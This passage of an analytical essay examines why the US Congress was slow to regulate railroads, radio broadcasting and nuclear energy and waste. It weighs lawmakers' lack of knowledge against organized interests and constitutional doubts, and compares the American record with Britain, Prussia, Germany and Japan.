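Poole and Rosenthal then tried to predict the same votes from five measures that Gilligan and colleagues had used: railroad capital, the return on railroad investment, the value of farmland, whether the district contained a rail center, and whether it lay north and west of Chicago. On the choice between Reagan's bill and Cullom's, guessing that every member voted with the majority would be right 56 percent of the time. The five measures raised this to 81 percent, the map to 92 percent, and both to 96 percent. On the House's January 1887 vote on whether to take up the compromise, the measures predicted 77 percent of members' votes correctly and the map 91 percent, and combining them was no more accurate than using the map alone.

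The measures did better than the map on a few votes, including the House's passage of Reagan's bill in 1886 and the Senate's last two votes on the compromise. They were also at a disadvantage because three of them described whole states, while a typical representative's place on the map rested on about 900 votes. Poole and Rosenthal reply that they found the same pattern in votes on minimum wages and strip mining. They add that a district's votes in Congress changed abruptly when it elected the other party, although its farms and railroads stayed much the same. In the 1884 elections alone, 61 House seats switched parties.

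Poole and Rosenthal's result counts against the theory that each district's freight bills decide its member's vote. It counts less against the broader interest-group explanation, because members' general voting positions also partly reflect economic interests. Northern investors had bought many southern railroads after the Civil War, so a law that held down charges could move money from North to South. Poole and Rosenthal think this regional conflict mattered at least as much as the one between short-haul and long-haul shippers.

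Their most useful finding about delay is how long a stable majority took to form. Members could trade support on railroads for support on silver coinage or tariffs, and voters who could not judge a railroad bill could at least see whether their representative had sided with the usual allies. These alliances held in December 1884 and January 1885, when opponents attacked the bill one section at a time and failed. But roll-call votes cover only bills that reached the floor, so they cannot show why the Senate ignored the McCrary bill in 1874, when the railroads' supporters may have needed only to keep it off the schedule.

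### Who wanted a law?

Farmers were the best-known supporters of regulation, but not the only ones. Merchants had led the pro rata movement, with farmers following, and the independent refiners supplied the first version of what became Reagan's bill. The entry *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* in the encyclopedia *Federalism in America* lists some railroad managers among those who asked Congress to act.

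In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko gave the railroads a much larger role in bringing about regulation. Railroads had tried to fix long-haul prices through pools, but members kept undercutting one another. Kolko argued that federal regulation served the railroads by curbing the undercutting that their own agreements could not stop. His view resembles Stigler's argument that industries often seek regulation, and it would mean that Congress was slow partly because the railroads were slow to want a law.

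This view fits poorly with the Act's outright ban on pools and with how Congress voted. Poole and Rosenthal estimate that representatives were less likely to vote for the compromise where railroads had more capital or earned higher returns. On the final vote, New England's members split evenly, while 91 percent of the votes from the former Confederate states were in favor.

Railroads could still have gained from a law they did not write. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, show how the short-haul rule could raise profits. Under the rule, a railroad has to charge at least as much for a long trip as for a short one, so cutting its Chicago price can force it to charge less in towns where it has no competitor. It therefore competes less fiercely for Chicago traffic, even without a pooling agreement. Short-haul prices fell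 after the Act and long-haul prices rose, although economists dispute whether the Act caused the rise.

The same study looked at how the prices of railroad and shipper securities responded to the Act. It found gains for short-haul shippers and for some railroads, mainly those with many short-haul markets that had escaped strict state regulation. It found no sign that the Act helped railroads collude. These results make an alliance between some railroads and some shippers plausible, but investors' reactions to a law are weak evidence about who pushed for it, or when.

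### Doubts about federal power

Many members of Congress thought that the Constitution barred them from regulating the railroads. States had chartered the railroads, and the prevailing opinion was that federal regulation would invade states' rights. Poole and Rosenthal give an example from the Civil War. The Baltimore and Ohio Railroad did not allow other lines to connect with its own in Baltimore, so in April 1861 Massachusetts troops on their way to defend Washington had to march through a hostile city to reach their next train. Four soldiers died in the fighting that followed. Congress still took no action against the railroad.

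States also faced a constitutional problem, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1819 that a corporate charter was a contract, which a state could not simply rewrite. But on March 1, 1877, in *Munn v. Illinois* and several railroad cases decided with it, the Court upheld state regulation of businesses that served the public. These rulings seem to have changed the mind of Reagan, who had believed that Congress lacked the power to regulate railroads and argued after *Munn* that it had that power.

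Constitutional doubt was therefore a third cause of the delay, along with ignorance and organized interests. It helps explain why Congress held no vote on railroad prices before 1874, but it cannot have been decisive in the House that year, when a majority voted for the McCrary bill three years before *Munn*. It also explains little of the decade between *Munn* and the Act. Some members may also have found states' rights a convenient argument against regulation, since railroad interests had close ties to the Republican Party, which controlled both chambers and the presidency until the end of Reconstruction.

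### What did Congress not know?

The best evidence for the knowledge-deficit explanation comes from the Senate committee that Cullom led. The committee argued in its report that railroads had expanded so fast that nobody could work out "with exactness" how they should relate to citizens and government during the expansion. This argument is close to the modern pacing problem. The committee also complained that, with a single clerk and no experts, it could not collect technical information and statistics as thoroughly as it wanted.

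But the committee began work in March 1885, after both chambers had passed bills, and reported within ten months. It held hearings in leading commercial cities and sent questions to state railroad commissioners, boards of trade, farmers' organizations and railroad managers. Because it could not master the details, it focused on whether Congress should legislate and what a law should cover. It concluded that setting rates by statute was impractical and recommended a national commission. Limited knowledge affected the form of the law more than its date, because Congress could leave the hard questions to a commission.

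Poole and Rosenthal offer more evidence for ignorance, suggesting that early votes followed no clear pattern "perhaps in part" because legislators were still learning how railroad regulation related to their other positions. But this meant learning who would gain and who would lose from regulation. One district might contain long-haul and short-haul shippers, a small local railroad, and a river port that hardly needed trains. Knowing more about locomotives or track would not have helped its representative decide how to vote. The scores also fell sharply between 1874 and 1878 before rising, which fits a change of coalition better than steady learning.

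Senators may not always have understood their own proposals. On May 12, 1886, they rejected one version of the short-haul rule by 23 to 24, passed a stricter-looking one by 26 to 24, and then adopted the first after all by 27 to 24, helped by a few Republicans who had missed the earlier vote. Poole and Rosenthal worked out the prices each version allowed and found that the two seemed to have identical effects in most cases. Any confusion was about the wording of a bill, which is policy complexity rather than technical complexity, and it delayed the Senate by less than a day.

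### Britain and Prussia

Britain and Prussia had much the same trains and passed general railroad laws decades before Congress did. Prussia passed its law in November 1838, the same autumn that the kingdom's first steam passenger line opened between Berlin and Potsdam. The law required companies to get the state's approval, gave the government a say over fares, made railroads liable for injuries without proof of fault, and allowed the state to buy a line after 30 years. Prussian officials had almost no domestic experience with railroads. Prussia also had no elected parliament, and the king could make law on his own.

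The British Parliament passed its first general railway act in 1840, ten years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. Companies had to notify the Board of Trade, a government department, before opening a line, report accidents, and admit its inspectors. In 1844 William Gladstone, who headed the board, proposed giving the state much stronger powers over fares and a right to buy railways. Many members of Parliament were railway directors or shareholders, and the companies' opposition persuaded the government to weaken the bill, though not to abandon it. The resulting act still required cheap daily trains for poorer passengers, but it let the state buy only new lines, and only after 21 years.

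These dates count against technical complexity as the reason for the American delay, because railroads were no harder to understand in Washington than in London or Berlin. But the dates make the United States look further behind than it was. American states had already regulated some of the same matters, often by setting routes and charges in the charters they gave railroads before the Civil War. Laws on unfair pricing are a fairer comparison. In 1854, Britain forbade railways to give "undue" preference to particular customers, 33 years before the Interstate Commerce Act, and it created a railway commission in 1873. Cullom's committee devoted a chapter of its report to English railroad law and the work of that commission.

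## Why did a US broadcasting law take until 1927?

Congress regulated radio much faster than it had regulated the railroads. It passed a general law on wireless about 13 years after the first commercial use in the United States, and one on broadcasting a little over six years after the first commercial broadcast. The two delays have different starting dates because wireless began as a way to send Morse code between two points, often a ship and the shore, and became a mass medium only in the 1920s.

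| Event | Wireless | Broadcasting |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1899 | 1920 |
| First organized demand | 1904 | 1922 |
| First general bill | by 1910 | 1921 |
| First general statute | 1912 | 1927 |

The 1899 date is when the *New York Herald* paid the inventor Guglielmo Marconi to report a yacht race by wireless. A board of government officials, rather than a firm or a campaign, made the 1904 demand. The first broadcasting bill came before the industry had asked for one.

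### The Titanic and the Radio Act of 1912

The Navy led the push for a wireless law. In 1906 the United States joined a conference in Berlin that drew up a wireless treaty. The treaty gave emergency messages priority and required stations to exchange messages whichever company had equipped them. The exchange requirement threatened Marconi's company, whose operators often refused to deal with rival systems. The Senate failed to ratify the treaty in 1908. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, wrote that commercial and amateur interests had "won the first round of the struggle" and went on opposing any law that would affect them.

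In 1910 Congress passed a narrow law requiring passenger ships to carry radio equipment and operators. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wireless Ship Act of 1910*, the law did not allocate frequencies or give distress calls priority.

The Titanic sank on April 15, 1912, killing more than 1,500 people. Amateur transmitters added to the confusion as shore stations tried to gather news, and Marconi's operators blamed the amateurs for it. According to notes to a reprint of the New York Herald's *President Moves to Stop Mob Rule of Wireless* (1912), Marconi's company had been the most vocal opponent of regulation until then. The media historian Kovarik counts six bills after the sinking. On August 13 Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912, which required anyone operating a transmitter to have a license from the secretary of commerce and labor.

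The Titanic disaster probably gets too much credit for the Radio Act of 1912. The Senate had already changed its mind and approved the Berlin treaty on April 3, eleven days before the ship struck the iceberg, so some kind of licensing law was likely anyway. The sinking may have brought it sooner. It also gave Marconi's company a reason to accept rules that fell hardest on amateurs, whom the Act confined to short wavelengths that most engineers then thought nearly useless.

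### How licensing broke down

On November 2, 1920, Westinghouse's Pittsburgh station, KDKA, broadcast the results of that day's presidential election. Westinghouse made radio receivers and wanted to sell them. By the end of 1922 the country had 576 stations.

Two stations on the same or neighboring frequencies can drown each other out. The Commerce Department, under Secretary Herbert Hoover, at first put nearly all broadcasters on one frequency and expected them to take turns. In 1923 it opened about 70 channels, but stations in the same city could not use neighboring ones. Regulators later settled on a gap of 50 kilohertz between stations in the same city. The broadcast band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilohertz, so a city had room for 20 stations at any moment, but Chicago had more than 40.

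Hoover dealt with the shortage by refusing new licenses, but he had little legal authority to do so. In 1912 the attorney general had advised that the secretary could not turn down a qualified applicant. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*, an appeals court reached the same conclusion in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* in 1923. That ruling still let Hoover choose each station's frequency and hours. In April 1926 a federal court in Illinois took away this power too, in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corp.* On July 8 the acting attorney general, William Donovan, agreed with the Illinois court.

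Hoover then stopped enforcing frequencies. By December about 75 new stations had gone on the air, and about as many existing ones had changed frequency. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Radio Act on February 23, 1927. It created a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which could grant free licenses lasting up to three years if a station would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

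### Did lawmakers misunderstand the problem?

Three well-known explanations of the Act share this outline. In all three, broadcasters needed exclusive rights to frequencies, and Congress chose free licenses over private ownership. The explanations differ on why Congress made that choice.

In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), the economist Ronald Coase argued that lawmakers had made an economic mistake in thinking the government had to hand out frequencies because there were too few for everyone. Almost everything is scarce. Nobody can grow wheat and park cars on the same piece of land at the same time, yet no commission hands out land. Someone owns it, and anyone with a more valuable use can buy it. Coase thought frequencies could work the same way, and that Congress had never "seriously faced" the possibility of using prices.

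This explanation relies on a lack of knowledge about markets rather than technology. Hoover was an engineer, and a better understanding of transmitters would not have corrected the mistake Coase described.

Coase relied heavily on officials' statements, including a 1943 Supreme Court opinion that is weak evidence of what legislators knew in 1926. The 1926 hearings are evidence against his view. The Commerce Department's solicitor, Stephen Davis, told senators that anyone who bought a station normally took over its frequency. The *Chicago Tribune* had bought a station this way for $50,000 in 1924. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free license instead, and the department turned it down. By 1926, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union put the price of a station there at $250,000. Senator James Couzens of Michigan objected that "anyone that buys the apparatus can control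 the situation".

Senators therefore knew that a market in frequencies existed, and some disliked it. A narrower version of Coase's argument may still hold, because the senators' exchanges were about sales of existing stations and do not show that senators had considered having the government auction frequencies.

### A bargain with the large broadcasters

Hazlett (1990) argues in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* that Congress knew about private ownership of frequencies and deliberately prevented it. His main example is *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*. In September 1926 a Chicago station moved to within 40 kilohertz of the *Tribune*'s station, WGN, and the *Tribune* sued. In November an Illinois judge ruled that WGN had the better claim because it had used its frequency first and built up an audience there. He ordered the other station to stay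 at least 50 kilohertz away until a final hearing. If other courts had followed his ruling, stations would in effect have owned their frequencies, and lawsuits could have ended the interference without a commission.

Hazlett argues that licensing served both large broadcasters and politicians better than private ownership of frequencies would have. A commission could keep out newcomers who, under private ownership, could have claimed unused frequencies. In return, politicians gained influence over a powerful new medium.

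The broadcasters' requests support the first half of this argument. At Hoover's radio conference in 1925, they asked for no new licenses and no further sharing of airtime. They also voted down a proposal to extend the band to 2,000 kilohertz, which would have made room for ten more stations in each city. The new commission gave them much of what they wanted. It decided against widening the band in April 1927, and in July it declined to renew 83 stations' licenses. The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933.

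Hazlett also argues that Hoover let the disorder grow to force Congress to act. Hoover did not appeal the *Zenith* ruling, although the earlier appeals court had let him assign frequencies. He refused to arrange a voluntary truce, which nearly all broadcasters wanted, and he held no radio conference in 1926 after holding several in the preceding years. His motive is inferred from these choices. He came closest to stating it when he remarked that he would welcome a test case.

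The *Oak Leaves* decision came too late to explain why Congress took up the subject. The House had passed a radio bill in March 1926 and the Senate another in early July, four months before the judge ruled. Twight (1998), in *What congressmen knew and when they knew it*, criticized Hazlett for getting the order of events wrong. Hazlett (1998), in *Oak Leaves and the origins of the 1927 Radio Act*, replied that the decision "helped motivate" Congress, a weaker claim than his earlier one that it "ignited legislative activity".

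His broader point doesn't depend on that case. In January 1926, Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska was already promoting a bill to reassert public ownership of the airwaves. He said he wanted any private claims to surface at once, not 25 years later.

Twight links knowledge and interests differently. She finds that some members of Congress manipulated how hard it was for their colleagues to get information about the bill. If she is right, some legislators were ignorant partly because of other legislators' strategy.

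### Fear of a radio monopoly

Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, agree with Hazlett that lawmakers understood private ownership of frequencies. They argue that Congress rejected it out of fear that a few owners would control political debate. Anyone could start a newspaper to compete with a newspaper trust, but if a trust bought all the frequencies, nobody could start a rival station. Moss and Fein compare this to a market in votes, which would give votes to the people who would pay the most for them but leave many others with no say.

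Their evidence comes from hearings and debates. Hoover told a House committee in 1924 that no person or group should have the right to decide what Americans could hear. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas warned in 1926 that a radio monopoly would leave American politics "largely at the mercy" of station owners. He voted against the House bill because he thought it did too little to stop monopoly.

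The final Act contained rules that fit these concerns. It barred monopolies in radio and stopped companies from combining radio with wire communication in ways that would reduce competition, a provision aimed mainly at the telephone company AT&T. It also denied licenses to foreigners and to companies in which they controlled more than a fifth of the voting stock. Moss and Fein point out that broadcasters had little reason to want this last rule, since it left fewer possible buyers for their stations. But the rule also kept out foreign competitors, so it doesn't clearly show that the Act went against broadcasters' interests.

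Moss and Fein accept that a coherent public argument does not prove a sincere motive. Hoover and others could have feared monopoly and still written rules that suited the largest stations. American broadcasters' lobbying is unlikely to be the only reason Congress rejected a market in frequencies, because no other country chose one either. Governments everywhere may have feared private control of radio, or they may all have wanted influence over it themselves.

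### Why the law did not come sooner

All three explanations account for the law's form better than its date. The major broadcasters and Hoover had wanted regulation since about 1922. Members of Congress introduced dozens of bills after 1921, three of which passed only one chamber. The industry was not blocking a law as it grew, contrary to what Callander's race would predict.

Congress delayed partly because Hoover's improvised system worked. He recalled in his memoirs that members of congressional committees kept telling him, "it is working well, so why bother?"

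The other reason was a dispute about who would control licensing. Representative Wallace White of Maine wanted the secretary of commerce to have the power, while Senator Clarence Dill of Washington wanted an independent commission. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) and the National Association of Broadcasters backed White's bill. Nonprofit stations, Senate Democrats and Republicans who opposed Hoover preferred Dill's. The compromise gave a commission the licensing power for one year, after which most of it would pass to the secretary. Congress kept extending the commission's term, as Dill had expected, so the large broadcasters lost on this point.

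Both chambers had passed their bills before Donovan's opinion of July 8 and the disorder that followed. The disorder therefore did not persuade either chamber that a law was needed, though it probably helped them agree on one. This resembles the last stage of railroad regulation, when both chambers had voted for a law but could not agree on a single version.

### The second vote, in 1934

In 1934 Congress replaced the radio commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and re-enacted the 1927 Act. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation ... in the 1934 Communications Act*, uses this decision to test the three explanations. Legislators had watched the system work for seven years, so their decision to keep it suggests they liked the results. He concludes that their choice fits a bargain with broadcasters and contradicts the other two explanations.

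The test provides good evidence against Coase's account. In 1929 the Senate asked the commission to draw up a schedule of license fees, and in 1932 the House passed a bill to charge them. Congress had therefore considered charging for frequencies before it renewed free licensing.

This argument is weaker against Moss and Fein. In 1934 the Senate voted 42 to 23 against reserving a quarter of broadcasting capacity for nonprofit stations, even though educational stations had declined. That vote is hard to explain if legislators wanted many voices on the air, but legislators who mainly feared control by a single owner could have been satisfied with competing commercial networks.

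The two votes were also not independent. *Federal Communications Commission* (1934), the Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce's transcript of hearings on the new bill, lists Dill as chairman, so the main author of the 1927 Act was reviewing his own work. Broadcasters were also richer and better organized by 1934, so a bargain with them that year would not prove that Congress had made one in 1927.

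### Why auctions took another 67 years

The government did not auction a radio license until July 1994. This delay was in revising a law rather than passing the first one, but it is the clearest evidence against ignorance as the explanation for delay. The law student Leo Herzel proposed auctions in print in 1951, eight years before Coase did. A congressman introduced a bill to auction television licenses in 1958, and President Jimmy Carter endorsed auctions in 1979. From 1981, the FCC and the White House budget office asked for them almost every year.

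Until the 1980s the FCC chose between competing license applicants by holding hearings on which would better serve the public. Congress then allowed lotteries for licenses outside broadcasting. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for about 1,400 cellular telephone licenses, many from people who had paid specialist firms to prepare the paperwork. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998) estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on this contest. The first auction sold ten nationwide licenses for $617 million in five days, and by April 1996 total sales had passed $20 billion.

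Hazlett attributes the long wait to the leverage that free licenses gave politicians. The First Amendment prevents the government from openly telling broadcasters what to say, but a station that must renew a valuable license has reason to avoid offending the people who oversee the regulator. He cites an estimate that the value of free licenses accounted for about 80 percent of the profits of stations in the main television band. Buyers at an auction would have paid for that value in advance, leaving politicians with less to offer stations or threaten to take away.

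This influence mattered less for mobile phones, which carry private conversations. As services like these grew more important, Congress found auctions easier to accept. It authorized them in 1993 but excluded radio and television broadcasting, as Hazlett's theory would predict.

The exclusion also fits the official defense of free licenses, that stations provide public service in return. Hazlett replies that regulators rarely obtained the service they promised. Henry Geller, a former FCC general counsel who had once championed the system, came to call its approach to renewals a failure. In 1997 Congress extended auctions to most new commercial broadcasting licenses but let existing television stations have their first digital channels for free. Stations that already held free licenses had become an organized interest with much to lose from a change.

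### Britain's earlier law

Britain passed its Wireless Telegraphy Act in 1904, seven years after Marconi founded his company in London and eight years before Congress passed a comparable law. The Act made it illegal to operate a wireless station without a license from the postmaster general. The equipment was much the same in both countries, so technical complexity cannot explain the gap.

Britain and the United States had different interests at stake. The British Post Office had run the inland telegraph as a state monopoly since 1870 and had a business to protect, and the Royal Navy wanted control of wireless in wartime. The Post Office gave Marconi's company something in return by agreeing to accept messages for its ship service at telegraph offices. In the United States, private companies ran the telegraph, and the Navy had to win over a Congress that sympathized with commercial and amateur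 operators. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons also faced fewer veto points.

Britain could regulate broadcasting without a new general statute because the postmaster general could already refuse licenses. When radio manufacturers asked to start stations in 1922, Post Office officials knew about the crowded American airwaves and pressed the firms to form a single British Broadcasting Company. A license fee on listeners and a royalty on radio sets funded it. Newspapers and news agencies feared the competition and won a rule against broadcasting news before seven in the evening. The government replaced the company with a public corporation, today's BBC, on January 1, 1927, less than eight weeks before Coolidge signed the Radio Act.

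American officials had to wait for a new law largely because Congress had not given the secretary of commerce the discretion to refuse licenses in 1912. With that power, Hoover could have lawfully refused them from the start.

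## Why did atomic energy get a law within a year, and nuclear waste only after decades?

Americans learned about atomic energy in August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima, and Congress passed a general law on it within a year. The country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened in December 1957, 11 years after the law, so the delay measured from first commercial use is minus 11 years. Few technologies were harder for legislators to understand, so the early law is the hardest case for the knowledge-deficit explanation. Congress did not pass a general law on disposing of the most radioactive waste until December 1982.

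The table measures each delay from the year someone first raised the question in public. The first organized demand would be a poor starting point for nuclear waste, because it came long after officials had described the problem.

| Question | Raised in public | General statute | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should control atomic energy? | 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 1 |
| May private firms own reactors? | 1950 | Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | 4 |
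| Who pays for a reactor accident? | 1954 | Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | 3 |
| Where should the waste go? | 1949 | Nuclear Waste Policy Act, 1982 | 33 |

### The scientists and the 1946 Act

The War Department began planning an atomic energy law in 1944, while the bomb was still secret. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced its bill on October 3, 1945. The May-Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, who could be a serving military officer, and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. May at first allowed only one day of hearings.

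Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected to the bill because they did not want the military to run atomic research and feared that the secrecy rules would stop them from sharing their work. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how they set up a federation in Washington, with a small office and one secretary, and won the support of the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation. President Harry Truman withdrew his support for the bill.

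The Senate gave the subject to a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut. The physicist Edward Condon advised the committee, and its members spent most of November and December learning about physics and the possible uses of atomic energy. On December 20 McMahon introduced a rival bill, which would put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, opposed it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists weak security and civilian custody of the weapons among his objections.

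The military eventually got a liaison committee to advise the commission. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and legislators tightened the secrecy rules. The Senate passed the bill on June 1 without a recorded vote, the House passed its version by 265 to 79 in July, and Truman signed the Act on August 1.

The senators' physics lessons took up perhaps two of the ten months between the first bill and the Act. Much of the remaining time went to the fight over whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy, which a better grasp of fission would not have settled. Senators also did not always take the scientists' advice. According to TIME's *THE CONGRESS*, they agreed that the country should keep the secret of the bomb, even though scientists insisted there was no secret to guard.

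The scientists were an organized interest as well as a source of knowledge. Miller (1948), in *A Law Is Passed*, called them "a major political factor" in the legislation. Byron Miller was an ally who had helped draft McMahon's bill, so he may have overstated their influence, but the May-Johnson bill did lose momentum within weeks of their protest. Their campaign delayed that bill and helped McMahon's become law, though with stricter secrecy than they wanted.

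In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress admitted that the effects of civilian use of atomic energy "cannot now be determined". It responded by giving the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a monopoly, under which only the government could own fissionable material and the plants that produced or used it. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation, point out that some of the most conservative members of Congress championed this monopoly after spending their careers fighting big government.

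Conditions for a quick law were unusually good. The government owned the technology, so there was no private nuclear industry to object, and strict secrecy kept most outsiders from learning enough to lobby on the details. The bomb also drew wide attention, and Truman's *Letter to Senator McMahon* urged the committee to act with "utmost speed". The case shows that legislators can act on a technology they barely understand, but not that they would if the subject were less frightening or an industry were already powerful enough to resist.

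### Private reactors and limited liability

In a June 1950 magazine article, David Lilienthal, who had recently resigned as AEC chairman, compared the monopoly to Soviet state ownership and called for the law's repeal. Around the same time, the chemical company Monsanto offered to build reactors at its own expense. It hoped to generate electricity and to help cover the cost by selling plutonium to the government for weapons.

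Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled nuclear bills for both chambers, held a month of hearings in 1953. Most witnesses thought firms would need government help to develop nuclear power. The government wanted firms involved because President Dwight Eisenhower favored private enterprise and officials feared that the Soviet Union would win influence abroad by developing civilian reactors first.

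The committee had a bill ready by April 1954. Its counsel took the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, which had re-enacted the radio licensing system. That summer's debate was largely about patents and whether private companies would monopolize nuclear power. Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of health dangers, which Congress left to the AEC in very general terms. Eisenhower signed the Act on August 30.

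During the hearings on that Act, Francis McCune of General Electric warned that a major accident might cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Insurers later formed pools that could offer about $60 million of cover for each plant. They had never offered another industry more than $15 million, but the nuclear firms wanted more than the pools could provide. In 1955 the head of Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, said the lack of insurance would not stop its reactor project. A year later he said the company would build the reactor but not fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem.

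Nobody could calculate the risk of a reactor accident. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety, told Congress that there were no standards yet for judging reactors, and that continued safety would also require "a good deal of luck". The AEC wanted unlimited government cover above the private insurance because it saw no sound basis for any particular limit. The Joint Committee chose $500 million, which its staff director, James Ramey, had suggested because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars.

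The Price-Anderson bill failed in 1956, after Democrats linked it to a plan for government-built reactors that the House rejected. In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The damage estimate was more than 12 times the combined private and government cover in the bill. Congress passed the bill anyway, and it became law on September 2, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

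The industry therefore got its law about three years after first asking, and party politics caused one of those years of delay. The industry needed the law partly because insurers didn't know the odds of an accident and so offered less coverage than they otherwise would have. Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, while supporters say it gives victims a surer source of compensation than ordinary lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that the industry still considers the cap a prerequisite for building reactors. The cap has risen to about $16.3 billion per accident, and in 2024 Congress extended the system to new reactors licensed through 2065.

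### Was geology the reason waste had to wait?

By 1957 the AEC was storing more than 62 million gallons of highly radioactive liquid, mostly at Hanford in Washington State, in underground tanks that it expected to last 20 years or more. That April a National Academy of Sciences committee reported that safe disposal was possible at many sites in the United States. It considered salt beds the most promising because they survive only where water has not reached them and cracks in salt close by themselves. The committee also warned that heat from the waste could weaken the salt and that caverns might collapse, and it wanted much more research before a final choice.

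The geology was therefore unsettled, but the AEC was in no hurry to settle it. In Mazuzan and Walker's account, waste was not a top priority for the agency, and the working group it set up to coordinate the subject did little or nothing after its first meeting in January 1958. Senator Clinton Anderson, a leading member of the Joint Committee, thought cost was a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty. Everyone could wait because the waste could be kept in tanks, and the industry expected to reprocess its used fuel rather than bury it.

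Even mildly radioactive waste could provoke strong opposition. In 1959 an AEC hearing examiner approved a Houston firm's plan to drop drums of low-level waste into the Gulf of Mexico. Local governments in Texas, the Louisiana legislature and the Mexican government objected. The AEC eventually let the firm collect the waste but did not allow dumping in the Gulf, mainly because of Mexico's opposition.

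Missing knowledge did cause a serious setback in Kansas. In 1970 the AEC chose an abandoned salt mine at Lyons for a permanent repository. State geologists pointed out that old oil and gas wells had pierced the salt nearby, and that water pumped into a neighboring mine had disappeared underground. The AEC gave up the site within two years. Salt remained usable, and since 1999 the federal government has buried long-lived military waste in a salt bed in New Mexico, where the nearest town wanted the project. But that waste gives off little heat, so burying it there does not resolve the Academy's concern about hotter material.

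Unsettled geology can explain the lack of a repository better than the lack of a statute. The 1982 Act made the government responsible for disposal and set up a process for finding two sites, but it did not name any. Congress could have passed such a law in 1957 with the knowledge it had then.

Demand for a nuclear waste law grew in the 1970s. California barred new reactors in 1976 until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The next year President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing, so used fuel piled up in pools beside the reactors and utilities needed the government to take it. Both chambers of Congress passed waste bills in 1980 but could not agree on how much say states should have over military waste.

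Under the 1982 compromise, utilities paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, and the federal government promised to start taking their spent fuel in 1998. A state could veto a site, but Congress could override the veto. Utilities were willing to pay for disposal, but states were much less willing to host it. But organized opposition explains only the last few years of delay before the Act, because for most of the earlier period there was no strong campaign for a waste law that opponents could have blocked.

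### The choice of Nevada

In May 1986 the Department of Energy narrowed the search for the first repository to sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington State. It also suspended the search for a second one, which had alarmed seven eastern and midwestern states in an election year. In December 1987 Congress dropped the Texas and Washington sites and ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Speaker of the House was from Texas and the majority leader from Washington, while Nevada had two of the 435 representatives.

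There was also a technical case for Nevada. The department's analysis had ranked Yucca Mountain first among five sites, and studying one site was much cheaper than studying three. But the same analysis had ranked the Washington site last, and the department had still kept it on the list. Once members of Congress had found a state they could outvote, they chose it without waiting for the detailed underground studies that were supposed to guide the decision.

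Nevada vetoed the Yucca Mountain waste repository in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto. By 2010 Nevada's Harry Reid was Senate majority leader, and the Obama administration moved to abandon the site. The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its safety review in 2015 and found that the proposal met the technical requirements but that the government lacked some of the necessary land and water rights. Nevada still disputed the science, and the commission never held the full licensing hearings that would have tested the state's objections.

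More than 99,000 tons of commercial used fuel are stored at 75 sites in 33 states, according to a House memo reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). About a quarter of these sites no longer have a working reactor. In July 2026, the Trump administration sought to move past Yucca Mountain and store waste in willing states, according to *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026). The administration named five states as candidates that month (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*).

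The plan offers states new nuclear projects along with the waste. *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home* (Portuondo, 2026) found Republican politicians competing to take waste that most states had long refused. This suggests that much of the earlier resistance was about what a host state would get in return, although no state has yet experienced the results of such a deal. Nevada's two Democratic senators introduced a bill in August to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently. The White House still needs Congress's support (Acharya, 2026, *Congress welcomes Trump's nuclear waste plan*). The 1987 choice of Nevada was still law when a House subcommittee examined the plan in mid-September.

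### Nuclear laws in other countries

Britain passed its own Atomic Energy Act in November 1946, giving control to a government minister. A licensing law followed in 1959, two years after a fire in a military reactor at Windscale, in northwest England, spread radioactive iodine over farmland. The fire made safety more urgent, but the law exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale. It applied to the electricity companies and private firms about to operate reactors, and limited their liability to £5 million.

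West Germany also passed its Atomic Act in 1959, before it had a nuclear power station. The Allies had barred it from nuclear development until 1955, and an earlier bill failed in 1957 when the government could not get the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. Like Congress, the German parliament combined licensing with a cap on liability. In Japan, a cross-party group of legislators secured the Atomic Energy Basic Act in December 1955, almost two years before the country's first research reactor started up. Japanese scientists had pressed for the law's principles of democratic, independent and open research.

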